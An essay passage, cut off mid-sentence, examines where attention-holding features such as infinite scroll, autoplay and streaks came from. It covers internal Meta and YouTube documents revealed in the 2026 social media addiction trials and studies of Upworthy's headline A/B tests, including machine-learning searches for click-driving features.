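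Most critics thought infinite scroll worked badly, and few worried that it would keep people scrolling too long. PhobosLab's *"Load More" is not the Answer* (2010) calls the idea "inherently broken" and gives the example of a blogger trying to find somebody's tweets from a few days earlier. This fault is serious for someone looking for a particular item, but it matters much less to someone browsing without a goal, as many people do in a feed.

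### Raskin's recollections

Raskin says that he invented infinite scroll to help people and didn't foresee how companies would use it. He summed this up as "incentives eat intentions" in NPR's *How will two landmark social media verdicts reshape how we use this* (2026). Documents from the time only partly support him. The complaint in the Humanized post was that a page break gives readers an "opportunity to leave the site", which they often take. In the abstract for his talk *Don't Make Me Click* (2008), Raskin promised that with few clicks and choices "more people stay and use your site". He gave a version of the talk at Google that April.

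Keeping people on a site was therefore part of the argument for the feature from early on. The later account could still be honest, since a designer who believes that people leave because clicking annoys them will naturally take longer visits as a sign of having helped. The documents show that Humanized expected the feature to keep people reading, but not that anyone there expected it to do so against readers' wishes.

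Raskin testified in New Mexico's case against Meta on 26 February 2026. *'Lifetimes Wasted' From Scrolling Tech, Meta's NM Jury Hears* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that he described himself as "an inventor" of infinite scroll. That description fits the record better than "the inventor". *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey to its power* (Swift, 2026) reports that he could not stop using the feature even though he understood the psychology behind it, and that he generally avoided the word "addiction".

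In the Center for Humane Technology podcast *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal*, Raskin recounts that Meta's lawyer told him during cross-examination that somebody else had published a blog post about inventing infinite scroll a couple of months before he did. Raskin answered that this would relieve him of a little guilt. The lawyer's point about who came first was reasonable, but it has no bearing on why Meta used the feature or what it did to users.

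At Tennessee's trial against Meta later in the year, Raskin said that fewer than ten lines of code had freed him from infinite scroll, according to Law360's *Instagram Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury Told*. The code added a delay. He had told NPR that before writing such software, he would leave in the middle of dinner to scroll in the bathroom. This is good evidence that knowing how a technique works doesn't protect everyone from it. But it is one person's experience, and it doesn't show that infinite scroll was the cause. A delay slows the supply of posts as well as the scrolling, so the posts themselves may have kept his attention.

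Building a feature also doesn't give someone special knowledge of its effects. Masters of Scale's *I regret it* gives Raskin's estimate that scrolling wastes half a million human lifetimes a month, while Morris, in *Newsletter*, gives it as 200,000 a day, about twelve times as much. If a lifetime is 75 years, the daily figure would require every person on Earth to scroll for about 16 hours a day. The monthly figure comes to about two hours a day for each of some five and a half billion social media users, which is possible only if nearly all their time on social media counts as wasted.

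### How the feature spread

In *Why infinite scroll's inventor wants to kill his creation*, from The Public's Radio, Raskin recalls explaining infinite scroll to Twitter, Google and other companies as a more efficient interface. Those conversations may have helped it spread, but it also spread through free software. In 2008 the web developer Paul Irish released a free plugin that added it to any WordPress blog. In *Release*, Irish assured bloggers that they wouldn't need to know any JavaScript, the language used to make web pages interactive. *The User Condition 02*, a chronology of web design from the Institute of Network Cultures, quotes his claim that the plugin kept users on a site "far better".

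Others fully adopted infinite scroll before the large social networks did. In 2009, Irish's *Infinite Scroll 1.4 Is Out. Twitter-style Now Supported!* announced an option that loaded more items only after a click, and described this as the Twitter or Facebook style. Those feeds had no separate pages, but readers still had a moment to decide whether to continue.

Some readers wanted infinite scroll enough to install it themselves. Hanselman's *Infinite Scroll WebSites via AutoPagerize* describes a browser add-on that looked for a site's link to the next page and joined the pages together. Nobody was measuring these readers' engagement to sell advertising, so convenience must account for at least some of the feature's appeal. Other readers disliked it. In MetaFilter's *Scrollin' scrollin' scrollin'* (2011), a member says the discussion site dropped infinite scroll because users disliked it,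 and asks how to get it back. A site that judged features by time spent might have kept it despite the complaints.

### Autoplay, pull-to-refresh, likes and streaks

Several other features also began with somebody trying to save users a step. In 2012 Netflix introduced Post-Play, which started the next episode of a series after a short countdown. YouTube followed in 2015 with "Up Next", according to the Institute of Network Cultures' chronology. YouTube's recommender selects the next video, whereas a person watching a series in order has already more or less chosen the next episode. Facebook's version of autoplay, which it tested from 2013, started videos silently as they came into view in the feed, removing the decision to start watching. For decades before all of these designs, television had kept playing unless the viewer did something.

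Loren Brichter built pull-to-refresh in 2009 for Tweetie, an iPhone app for reading Twitter. Readers at the top of the list could drag it down to check for new posts, so the app didn't need a separate button that would take up space on a small screen. Twitter bought Tweetie in 2010 and later received a patent on the gesture that names Brichter as the inventor. In 2017 Brichter said that pull-to-refresh was addictive and that he hadn't been mature enough to think about this when he made it. Like Raskin's regret, this is better evidence of what he had come to believe than of what he intended eight years earlier. Apps can now fetch new posts without any gesture, so pull-to-refresh is largely unnecessary. Companies may have kept it because they found it held people's attention, or just because users expect it.

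BGR's *Insiders Say They Designed Social Media To Be 'Behavioral Cocaine'* names Leah Pearlman as a co-inventor of Facebook's Like button. Staff began working on an "awesome button" in 2007 and released it as Like in February 2009. FriendFeed, a smaller social network, had already introduced a button with the same name and function in 2007. Andrew Bosworth, an engineer who worked on Facebook's version, later recalled that it failed several reviews with Mark Zuckerberg. One worry was that people would click the button instead of writing comments, and test data helped to settle it by showing that they still commented. An engagement measure therefore influenced whether Facebook released the button, but people at more than one company had already thought of it.

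Streaks fit the pattern of convenience least well, because they don't save anyone a step. Snapchat introduced them in 2015. A number beside a friend's name counts the consecutive days on which both people have sent each other a picture or video, and the count is lost if either misses a day. This gives both people a reason to come back the next day, whether or not they have anything to send. Streaks were already familiar from school prizes for unbroken attendance and from Duolingo, a language-learning app that counted consecutive days of practice. Learners may well want that pressure. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, also displayed streaks but removed them in 2016, which shows that a company can give up a technique that encourages daily visits.

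### Whether later selection counts as optimization

If companies kept infinite scroll because tests showed that it raised engagement, optimization contributed to the feature, but far less than Scott, Williams, Raskin and their colleagues did by coming up with it. A test contributes more information when it rules out more possibilities. Choosing between two equally plausible versions supplies one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, while choosing the best of a million supplies about 20 bits, since 2^20 is roughly a million. A company that compared a paged feed with an endless one got at most one bit from the result.

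However, many small tests can add up. A company might test how early to load the next posts, how much space to leave between them and whether to show readers that they have caught up. After a hundred such tests, the feed could hold people's attention in a way that nobody had planned, and much of that effect would be due to optimization. As with slot machines, establishing this for a particular app would require records of the versions that lost in testing, which blog posts and patents rarely contain.

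Optimization may better explain why infinite scroll is so common than how it began, but convenience, free software and imitation could also explain its popularity. Companies did not need tests to discover that readers often leave when a page ends, because Humanized had already written about this in 2006.

Competition can also keep a feature in place without any new test. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in Tennessee in July 2026 that rivalry with TikTok and Snapchat pushed the company to prioritize Reels, its short videos, and to avoid researching how features such as infinite scroll affected young users (Swift, 2026, *Competitive pressure on Meta sidelined addiction concerns, Tenn. jury hears*). If Béjar is right, competition gave Meta a commercial reason to keep infinite scroll and not to study whether young users would be better off without it.

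## Company papers and sworn testimony from the 2026 trials

In 2026, lawsuits over harm to young people made public some internal records, including emails, slides and chats, from Meta and from Google, which owns YouTube. Such records are missing for most interface features. Rachel Lanier, one of the lawyers who won the Los Angeles case against the two companies, reproduced many of these records in a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (2026). *YouTube* (2026), a selection of exhibits by the campaign group Tech Oversight, adds others.

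The companies had to hand over these documents, so there is little doubt that employees wrote them. But lawyers and campaigners picked them because they look bad for the companies. A memo in which staff dropped a feature because viewers disliked it would have been no use to the plaintiff, so we can't tell from this selection how typical the documents were.

Some documents show that a company intended to increase use, and others show that an employee understood a psychological mechanism. In the most recent document below, a Meta employee describes leaving the search for engaging content to software that maximizes a number.

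| Date | Document | Author | Evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2012 | Email about "viewer addiction" | A Google employee | Intent to raise use |
| 18 March 2013 | Slides on watch time and autoplay | YouTube staff | Intent to raise use |
| 2013 or 2015 | Slides on slot-machine rewards | Tristan Harris, Google | Knowledge of a mechanism |
| 4 February 2016 | Slide on being "addictive" | YouTube's main app team | Intent to raise use |
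| April 2018 | Slides on "tricks" for binge-watching | YouTube's user researchers | Knowledge of a mechanism |
| 24 October 2023 | Chat about the core algorithm | Meta employees | Delegation of the search to a metric |

### YouTube's goals from 2012 to 2016

The 2012 email contains notes on a review of an iOS app for creators, including the line "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction." Lanier presents this as YouTube's internal goal, but Tech Oversight identifies the writer only as a Google employee. The line could record a settled policy, one person's ambition for one app, or a joke. Even if it records a policy, it doesn't mention a technique, so it isn't evidence of where any technique came from.

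The March 2013 slides are more informative because YouTube prepared them for a staff meeting and they contain a plan. Its "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" was to raise viewing from 175 million hours a day to one billion by 2016. According to Lanier, this nearly sixfold increase required growth of 45% to 56% a year. Another slide describes "Big Rocks", an initiative to increase the number of daily viewers and the watch time per visit through features including autoplay, queueing and resume.

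YouTube's staff had connected autoplay with watch time about two years before the company launched "Up Next", so an automated search is unlikely to have come up with the idea. The staff may not have invented it either, because Netflix's Post-Play and television schedules already worked this way. The slides are evidence of why YouTube wanted autoplay, but they don't establish where its staff got the idea.

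The other two features on the list are mostly conveniences. Queueing lets viewers line up videos they have chosen, and resume takes them back to where they stopped. Both can raise watch time by giving people what they want.

In February 2016 the team behind YouTube's main app wrote on a slide that it aspired to make an app that was "Addictive" and that the experience "should compel users to come back more and more often". People in the technology business often use "addictive" as praise, but "compel" makes it harder to read the slide as wholly innocent. The slide is stronger evidence of intent than the 2012 email because the team was stating its own aims, but neither document describes a method.

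In a document for a 2019 strategy meeting, quoted by Tech Oversight, YouTube employees wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with their efforts to improve digital wellbeing.

### Harris's slides and YouTube's research on its users

While still at Google, Tristan Harris explained how such features work in his presentation *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention*. Lanier dates it to 2015, but Marsden's *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*, which includes a transcript, dates it to 2013. Harris told colleagues that unpredictable rewards are the most addictive kind, and that this is why slot machines make the most money at casinos. He asked whether people pull down their inbox because they have decided to check for email or because they want to feel the reward, and called such products "attention casinos".

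In the presentation, Harris, a Google employee, criticized the company's products by comparing them to slot machines. Lanier cites this as evidence that Google itself made the comparison. Harris proposed designs with fewer unpredictable rewards, and suggested combining notifications into digests so that they would interrupt people less often. His examples came from Facebook as well as Google. More than 1,500 Google employees had joined an internal group on the subject, so knowledge of the mechanism had evidently spread well beyond Harris, but that doesn't mean that anyone used it to design products. The presentation could not have inspired pull-to-refresh, infinite scroll or the Like button, because all three existed by 2009, before either of its possible dates.

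Harris also explained why companies might keep features their own staff considered harmful. He argued that successful products compete by exploiting the same human weaknesses, so a company that stops becomes less successful.

In April 2018 YouTube's user researchers prepared slides on how watching videos affects wellbeing. They described "tricks to encourage binge-watching", such as autoplay and recommendations, and compared the "quick fix" of short videos to the reward from drugs. The slides show that YouTube's staff had been told of a possible problem, but they are weak evidence of what the designers had in mind. Although Tech Oversight treats them as YouTube's description of its own intentions, user researchers often summarize other people's findings, and Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer showed the jury YouTube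 documents that referred to outside research. YouTube had also been using autoplay for three years when the slides were prepared.

### Meta's chat about its core algorithm

On 24 October 2023, Meta employees were discussing a lawsuit that state attorneys general had filed against the company. One complained in a group chat that the core algorithm was "literally just mathematically optimizing for vpvs and sessions" for teenagers, as for everyone else. "Vpvs", or viewport views, count the items that appear on people's screens, and sessions are separate visits to the app. Others made fun of the company for building 30 safety tools nobody had asked for while avoiding the one change people were asking for.

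The message describes a recommender optimizing for its targets. If a certain kind of post makes 14-year-olds open the app more often, the software can show them more of it without anyone having written a rule about 14-year-olds, and perhaps without anyone at Meta knowing what those posts have in common. Meta's staff would not have designed whatever the software found, but they are still responsible for choosing its targets, and one person in the chat thought the company could change course "at very little topline cost".

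The chat doesn't establish that the software found anything new. It doesn't mention any kind of post that the algorithm favoured, and tabloid editors could have recognised everything that did well. "Literally just" is probably also an exaggeration, because large ranking systems usually combine many predictions, and the writer was arguing with colleagues rather than documenting code. To learn what the software found, researchers would need to compare records of which posts rose in teenagers' feeds with earlier media.

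Meta's managers used similar measures to judge their own work. In a self-review for the second half of 2022, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that his main goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, as measured by sessions, time and sharing, "particularly with teens". A more ambitious goal was to overtake TikTok in time spent worldwide. Such goals affect which features a company keeps, even when people propose every feature.

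Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, said in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* that the company chooses notifications for the rate at which they bring people back. People or simple templates supply the wording, and a metric determines which notifications to send. He also said that infinite scroll and autoplay "were designed to increase the amount of time spent". Béjar worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021, so he is a good witness to why those companies wanted the features. But he wasn't there when Sabre, Microsoft and Humanized built early versions of infinite scroll, mainly for convenience.

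Béjar's most specific example is the message "you're all caught up," which Instagram showed people when they had seen every new post from the accounts they followed. Instagram later placed suggested posts below the message so people could keep scrolling. Its staff had built a stopping point and then weakened it, and they didn't need optimization to come up with the idea.

### What the companies said in court

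Mark Zuckerberg testified in February that increasing engagement time on Instagram was not Meta's goal, according to Semafor's *Meta CEO testifies in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Mosseri's wish to overtake TikTok in time spent, unless Zuckerberg meant that time was a measure of success and not the product's purpose.

Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, testified a few days later that YouTube is "not designed to maximize time" but to give people the most value. When the plaintiff's lawyer asked about the billion-hour goal, autoplay and recommendations, he replied that YouTube doesn't want anybody to be addicted to anything. He added that YouTube offers viewing timers and reminders to take a break.

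Goodrow could have been sincere even though the slides set a target in hours, because a company may treat watch time as a sign that viewers are getting something worthwhile. As with Kleinberg and colleagues' bowl of chips, though, the hours alone can't show whether they are. The target is poor evidence that YouTube meant to trap people, and meeting it wouldn't be good evidence that viewers were better off.

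Goodrow also argued that relentless scrolling would be a failure for YouTube, because it would mean the recommendations weren't helping people find what they wanted. That argument is reasonable for someone looking through a menu of long videos. It doesn't apply to autoplay, which can keep a person watching for hours without scrolling, or to a feed of short videos, where people scroll to get to the next one.

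### Verdicts, appeals and settlements

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case was a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, who said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google had designed the two services negligently and had failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the liability to Meta and 30% to Google. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

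On 9 June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found ample evidence for the jury's decision and held that neither the First Amendment nor Section 230 protected the companies, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Section 230 is part of a 1996 federal law that generally shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube filed its own six days later.

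The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, in August. Béjar testified that employees were obsessed with user numbers and that the culture Zuckerberg had created made safety features almost impossible to deliver, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). On 26 August, less than ten days into the trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

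Under the settlement, Meta has to restrict teenagers' use at night, hide like counts from them by default and let them choose a chronological, non-personalised feed. Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. The chronological option removes the automated search from a teenager's feed, whereas the night restriction applies whatever the feed contains.

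Later cases have had mixed results. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial* that a second Los Angeles trial, with two teenage plaintiffs, was due to open in November, but TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap settled on confidential terms. Because of the settlements, lawyers lost a chance to present more internal papers in open court. That month a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

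None of these outcomes shows who discovered a technique. The jury in Los Angeles had to decide whether the companies had taken reasonable care and whether their negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. A company can be negligent in how it uses a feature it copied from a rival, and someone who built an early version, as Raskin did with infinite scroll, may have done nothing wrong.

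### The dispute over "addiction"

In opening statements, Google's lawyer said that YouTube is not social media and that using it is not an addiction, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Google lawyer on YouTube*. Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that the companies could also argue on appeal that the plaintiff had not cleanly proved causation, because she had suffered earlier trauma.

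The critics have a reasonable case against the word "addictive". The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Employees who call an app addictive aren't making a diagnosis, and the companies' own figures don't establish one either. In a 2018 document, YouTube's wellbeing staff estimated that about 32 million people aged 13 to 24, or roughly 10% of its users in that age group, habitually watched for more than two hours a day. Tech Oversight describes them as trapped, but some may have been watching as much as they wanted. The same document linked watching past midnight with an 88% higher likelihood of emotional and behavioural problems, but troubled teenagers may also sleep badly and watch videos because they are awake.

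A feature can be an attention exploit without causing addiction. In an August 2024 draft on teenage viewers, YouTube's product managers named "prolonged unintentional use" as one of the two biggest challenges for teenagers' wellbeing on the service. That phrase is much closer than "addictive" to the definition of an exploit, and it avoids the medical dispute over addiction.

### Whether courts can separate design from content

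K.G.M.'s lawyers built their case around features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230 would probably have blocked a claim about particular videos. Judge Kuhl held that the law does not cover the companies' design choices and noted that she had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026).

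Goldman thinks the distinction is illusory because social media services are publishers, and publishing includes gathering, organizing and distributing content. He argues that if plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by suing over design, they will always do so and the law will protect no one. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, replies that courts already distinguish between a book's content and its printing. He thinks social media developers are more like the printer, and that a claim that a company should not have built a feature has little to do with the law's original purpose.

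Dickinson's argument works best for autoplay, which starts the next video regardless of its content, so a court can assess the feature without judging any of the videos. Goldman's objection is stronger for recommenders. Optimizing for sessions is a design choice, but it affects users only through the posts the recommender shows them. Infinite scroll falls between the two because it works the same way in every feed but won't hold anyone for long if the posts are dull.

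YouTube's 2024 draft said that concerns about unintentional use were loudest for short videos, because of their "lack of depth and infinite feed experience". Lack of depth is a property of the content, so the draft attributed the concerns to both the content and the feed. Tech Oversight, however, reads the passage as an admission that the feed, not the content, keeps teenagers watching.

The legal strategy has also affected the evidence about origins. Because jurors had to disregard content, the plaintiff's lawyers had much more reason to look for documents about features than for documents about which kinds of video or post the recommenders favoured. The public record from the trials therefore contains the most evidence about autoplay, scrolling and notifications, which people plainly designed, and the least about content patterns, where an automated search would have had the most room to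 find something nobody had thought of.

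## Headline experiments in which people wrote and tests chose

The trials against Meta and Google revealed little about which content held people's attention. Researchers have a much better record for headlines because they can study A/B tests from the American website Upworthy, including the versions that lost. Upworthy began in 2012 and soon became known for headlines that many people found hard not to click. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) published 32,487 of its tests from January 2013 to April 2015. The site served the competing versions about 538 million times.

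### How Upworthy tested headlines

Upworthy's staff looked around the web for material that they thought deserved more attention, then gave it new headlines. In a slide deck from 2012, which Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023) quotes, the company instructed editors to write 25 headlines for every item. Some would be terrible, but desperate writers would start to think differently, and number 25 would be "a gift from the headline gods". A test then went through these steps:

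1. Editors chose the most promising headlines, usually four or five, and paired them with pictures.
2. Upworthy's software gave each visitor one of these versions at random, as a link to the story.
3. Editors watched a dashboard that counted how many people had received each version and how many had clicked.
4. They decided when to stop. If they disliked the results, they could write new versions and start another test.
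5. They picked one version to use across the site. They sometimes overruled the test and chose a headline that had not come first.

People wrote every headline and did much of the selecting. If all 25 headlines are equally likely to be the best at the start, finding the best one takes about 4.6 bits of information. Editors supplied about 2.5 bits by cutting the list to about four, and the test supplied at most about two.

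The results of one test could also influence what editors wrote for the next. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* credits Upworthy and similar sites with using experiments to identify the style now called clickbait. Other publishers copied it, and in 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to show less of it.

A scholar noticed a flaw in the archive: the versions in some tests had suspiciously unequal numbers of viewers. Matias (2024) traces the problem to the period from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. The likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It probably served everyone the same version until the copy expired, then moved on to the next, so people who saw different headlines had visited at different times. This may have affected 22% of the tests. The teams that had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without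 those tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

### What a negative word adds

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used the archive to measure how a headline's wording affects clicks. They explored a small part of the data and registered their hypotheses before receiving the 22,743 tests for the main analysis. After they removed the tests that varied only the picture, 12,448 remained, with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. They counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story, adjusting for length and complexity.

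In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to

1.39% × 1.023 = 1.42%.

That is about three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the site served the headline.

No editor could have noticed such a small effect in a single test. On average, a headline in the analysis had about 3,800 viewers and 52 clicks. A negative word would add roughly one click, while chance would typically move the count by about seven. A test of two headlines would need about two million viewers for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one word. Upworthy's editors could use the tests to pick out an unusually strong headline, but researchers could see the general effect of negative words only by combining thousands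 of tests. Positive words were slightly more common than negative ones in the tested headlines, so the tests evidently hadn't led editors to use mostly negative wording.

Robertson and colleagues expected words of sadness, fear and anger all to attract clicks. Sad words did, but fearful words reduced clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The team suggests that fear and anger may matter more for what people share in public than for what they read in private. The archive is therefore better evidence that alarming headlines attract clicks with words about loss than with words about danger.

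In a response to the study, Upworthy called the effects modest, the data old and the basic idea familiar. It also objected that a negative word doesn't make a headline negative. "Wrong" was the most common negative word in the sample, and one Upworthy headline used it to promise pictures that would overturn the classic image of a farmer as a man. The objection has some merit because Upworthy assigned whole headlines at random, not single words, so part of the effect could come from the phrases that negative words tend to appear in. Robertson and colleagues got similar results with two other dictionaries, but those may well classify "wrong" in the same way.

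The study carefully measured something editors already believed. Journalists had long said "if it bleeds, it leads", and the penny papers had acted on the same idea in the 1830s. According to Nieman Lab, two separate teams even submitted the finding to the same publisher at the same time, then combined their work. The archive can't show whether negative words are an attention exploit, because it records clicks but not whether readers were glad they clicked.

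### Headlines that hold something back

Upworthy's best-known method was the "curiosity gap". The psychologist George Loewenstein had argued in 1994 that curiosity comes from a gap between what people know and what they want to know. In later experiments with trivia questions, people were most curious when they were about half sure of the answer.

A writer can open such a gap with forward reference, in which the headline uses a word such as "this" or "he" for something that only the article identifies. Blom and Hansen studied the technique in online headlines in 2015. A draft of *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2021) gives the example "This is what happened when he said sorry!" Upworthy's founders used a similar technique in one of their first successes, when they replaced the caption "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What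 They Got". The video drew 17 million views, but there was no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of them came from the caption.

Controlled experiments had conflicting results. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine earlier findings. Two favoured curiosity headlines, three went against them and four were inconclusive or mixed. The Engaging News Project, for example, found that forward reference made no difference to readers' reactions, while question headlines put them off.

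Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the findings conflicted because earlier researchers had sorted headlines into only two kinds. They instead scored each headline for concreteness by averaging ratings of its individual words on a five-point scale. "Tomato" and the names of people, places and organisations score 5, while "idea" scores 1.62. When 176 people rated a sample of headlines, their judgments matched the scores fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias then compared only headlines that had appeared with the same picture, which left 8,977 tests.

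| Average concreteness of the headlines in a test | Share of tests | Effect of a more concrete headline |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.58 | 8.7% | More clicks |
| 2.58 to 3.06 | 40.4% | No clear effect |
| Above 3.06 | 50.9% | Fewer clicks |

In tests with the vaguest headlines, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a vaguer one. In tests with the most concrete headlines, it predicts 1.06% for a more concrete headline and 1.17% for a vaguer one. Editors could therefore withhold too much information, but more often they would have gained clicks by withholding more.

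Upworthy's visitors may have been unusually drawn to vague headlines, since many had come to the site by clicking on one. Concreteness is also an imperfect measure of what a headline withholds. The advertisement that began "They Laughed When I Sat Down at the Piano" names a concrete object but leaves out how the story ends. Pronouns provide some separate evidence that withholding information attracts clicks. In 24,333 pairs of headlines, *Linguistic effects on news headline success* found that words such as "he", "she" and "they" raised the click rate, while "we" lowered it. This is consistent with forward reference attracting readers, although "she" may also attract them because it signals a story about a person.

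Curiosity headlines were in use long before these tests, as the piano advertisement from the 1920s shows. Psychologists had also found that too little or too much information can weaken curiosity before Aubin Le Quéré and Matias looked for that pattern in headlines. The tests added more exact information about how much a headline of this known form should withhold.

People are unreliable at predicting which headline will win. The published version of Banerjee and Urminsky's study (2025) examined features that earlier research and industry advice had identified as important. The features did affect clicks, but the research and advice did not always predict whether a feature would help or hurt. *LOLA* (2024) gave people pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates, asked which was catchier, and concluded that the task is not trivial.

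At least one preference extends beyond Upworthy: *Reading dies in complexity* found that readers favoured simpler headlines at a second publisher too.

### Why click rates fell

Upworthy's click rates dropped steeply as the site aged. In Robertson and colleagues' model, a story published one standard deviation later in the site's life had about 27% lower odds of a click. One standard deviation more negative wording raised the odds by only 1.5%. The team suggests that Upworthy's headlines worked best while the style was new to readers. Upworthy also says that the style lost its novelty around 2014, and that its editors no longer test headlines.

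Fading novelty is plausible, but Matias and colleagues' description of the site suggests other causes. The layout changed over time, and the links in a test sometimes appeared at the bottom of the page. Visitors who never scrolled that far still counted as viewers, so moving the links could have lowered the click rate even if nobody was tired of the headlines. The audience also changed. Many people arrived through social media, and one popular article could fill a test with its fans. A site that grows quickly may also reach more people with little interest in it.

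The decline was in how often people clicked on headlines of every kind, so it can't show that any one technique wore out, although Nieman Lab describes it as a weakening of the effect of positive and negative words. Upworthy had no control group, such as a set of plain headlines used throughout, which would have made the causes easier to separate.

Researchers could still compare headlines within each test. If readers grew tired of curiosity headlines in particular, the lead of those headlines over plainer ones for the same story should have shrunk between 2013 and 2015. A change in layout would more likely lower the click rates of both. The archive's dated pictures of the site and daily audience figures would help with this work.

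### What software found in the same headlines

In the studies above, researchers decided which features to look for. Other researchers have had software search the archive for features they had not proposed. This comes closer to automated discovery, although people wrote all the headlines.

In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) combined language models with other machine learning and psychology experiments to produce hypotheses about what makes people click, then tested some of these on 1,600 further A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts. Headlines that described physical reactions did better, and those that focused on the good side of human behaviour did worse. Mentions of videos and other multimedia raised engagement in one of the two settings and lowered it in the other.

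In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched more widely. Their method first turns each headline into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild those numbers from only a few features at a time, which tends to make each feature correspond to one recognisable idea. A statistical model then selects the 20 features that best predict which of two headlines for the same story got more clicks. Finally, a language model compares headlines in which a feature is strong with others in which it is weak and describes the difference.

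The team used about 8,800 pairs of headlines for this search and kept another 4,400 to check the results. A second language model marked which of the new headlines fitted each description. Fifteen of the 20 features still predicted clicks after a correction for testing many features. Three rival methods produced between one and five such features each. The table lists six of the fifteen. For each, it gives the difference in win rate between headlines with and without the feature, and an earlier record of a similar idea.

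| Feature of the headline | Difference in winning rate | Similar idea on record earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is surprised, shocked or unprepared | +16 points | Sensational headlines of the 1890s |
| A situation that causes discomfort or embarrassment | +16 points | The piano advertisement of the 1920s |
| A woman and her personal journey | +14 points | Human-interest stories in popular newspapers |
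| A response to offensive behaviour | +9 points | Rows on television talk shows |
| A question to the reader | −12 points | The Engaging News Project's experiment |
| Actions that help a community | −16 points | The newsroom preference for bad news |

Together, the new features considerably improved researchers' predictions. Movva and colleagues used a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Batista and Ross's five hypotheses scored 0.59, and adding the 15 new features raised this to 0.70. Each of the 15 remained significant alongside the earlier five, but no single feature predicted much by itself. Headlines that mentioned photographs or other images won 26 percentage points more often than the rest, yet that feature alone scored only 0.51, which implies that few headlines had it.

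Movva and colleagues call some of these discoveries novel, and they are new compared with earlier studies of the same archive. For instance, Robertson and colleagues had found that negative words increase clicks. The new descriptions are more specific and mention embarrassment and offensive behaviour. A writer could use them more easily than a list of negative words.

But none of the features is clearly without precedent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), much the same team, explain the distinction in a later paper, *Position*. They call a concept "unknown" if researchers could not have named it in advance as the answer to their question, even if they understand it well once they see it. Their example is surprise, which everybody knows about but a researcher might not have expected to predict clicks.

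The software may still have been the first to measure some effects separately. Coupon counts could not show how many replies to the piano advertisement were due to the narrator's embarrassment. People had used the pattern before anyone recorded its effect, as with the closed mouth on MrBeast's thumbnails. The measurement is still uncertain because features tend to occur together. A headline about offensive behaviour often also describes a confrontation with a satisfying end. A stricter test would use new pairs of headlines that differ in only one feature.

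The method is also more likely to find familiar patterns than strange ones. It can detect only features that occur in headlines people have already written, and it describes them in ordinary language. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that some features may have no accurate description. These could include an exploit that nobody had thought of, as well as a lot of noise.

More recent systems give software a larger role. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a program that proposes and tests hypotheses on several tasks, including predicting which of two headlines will win. A rule requiring novelty makes its hypotheses more varied by keeping it from repeating common explanations. To establish that nobody had the same idea earlier, researchers would still have to search old newspapers and advertising manuals.

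In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026), a language model writes the headlines as well. A second model then estimates how likely a particular user is to click on each one and selects

the headline y with the highest P(click | u, y, c),

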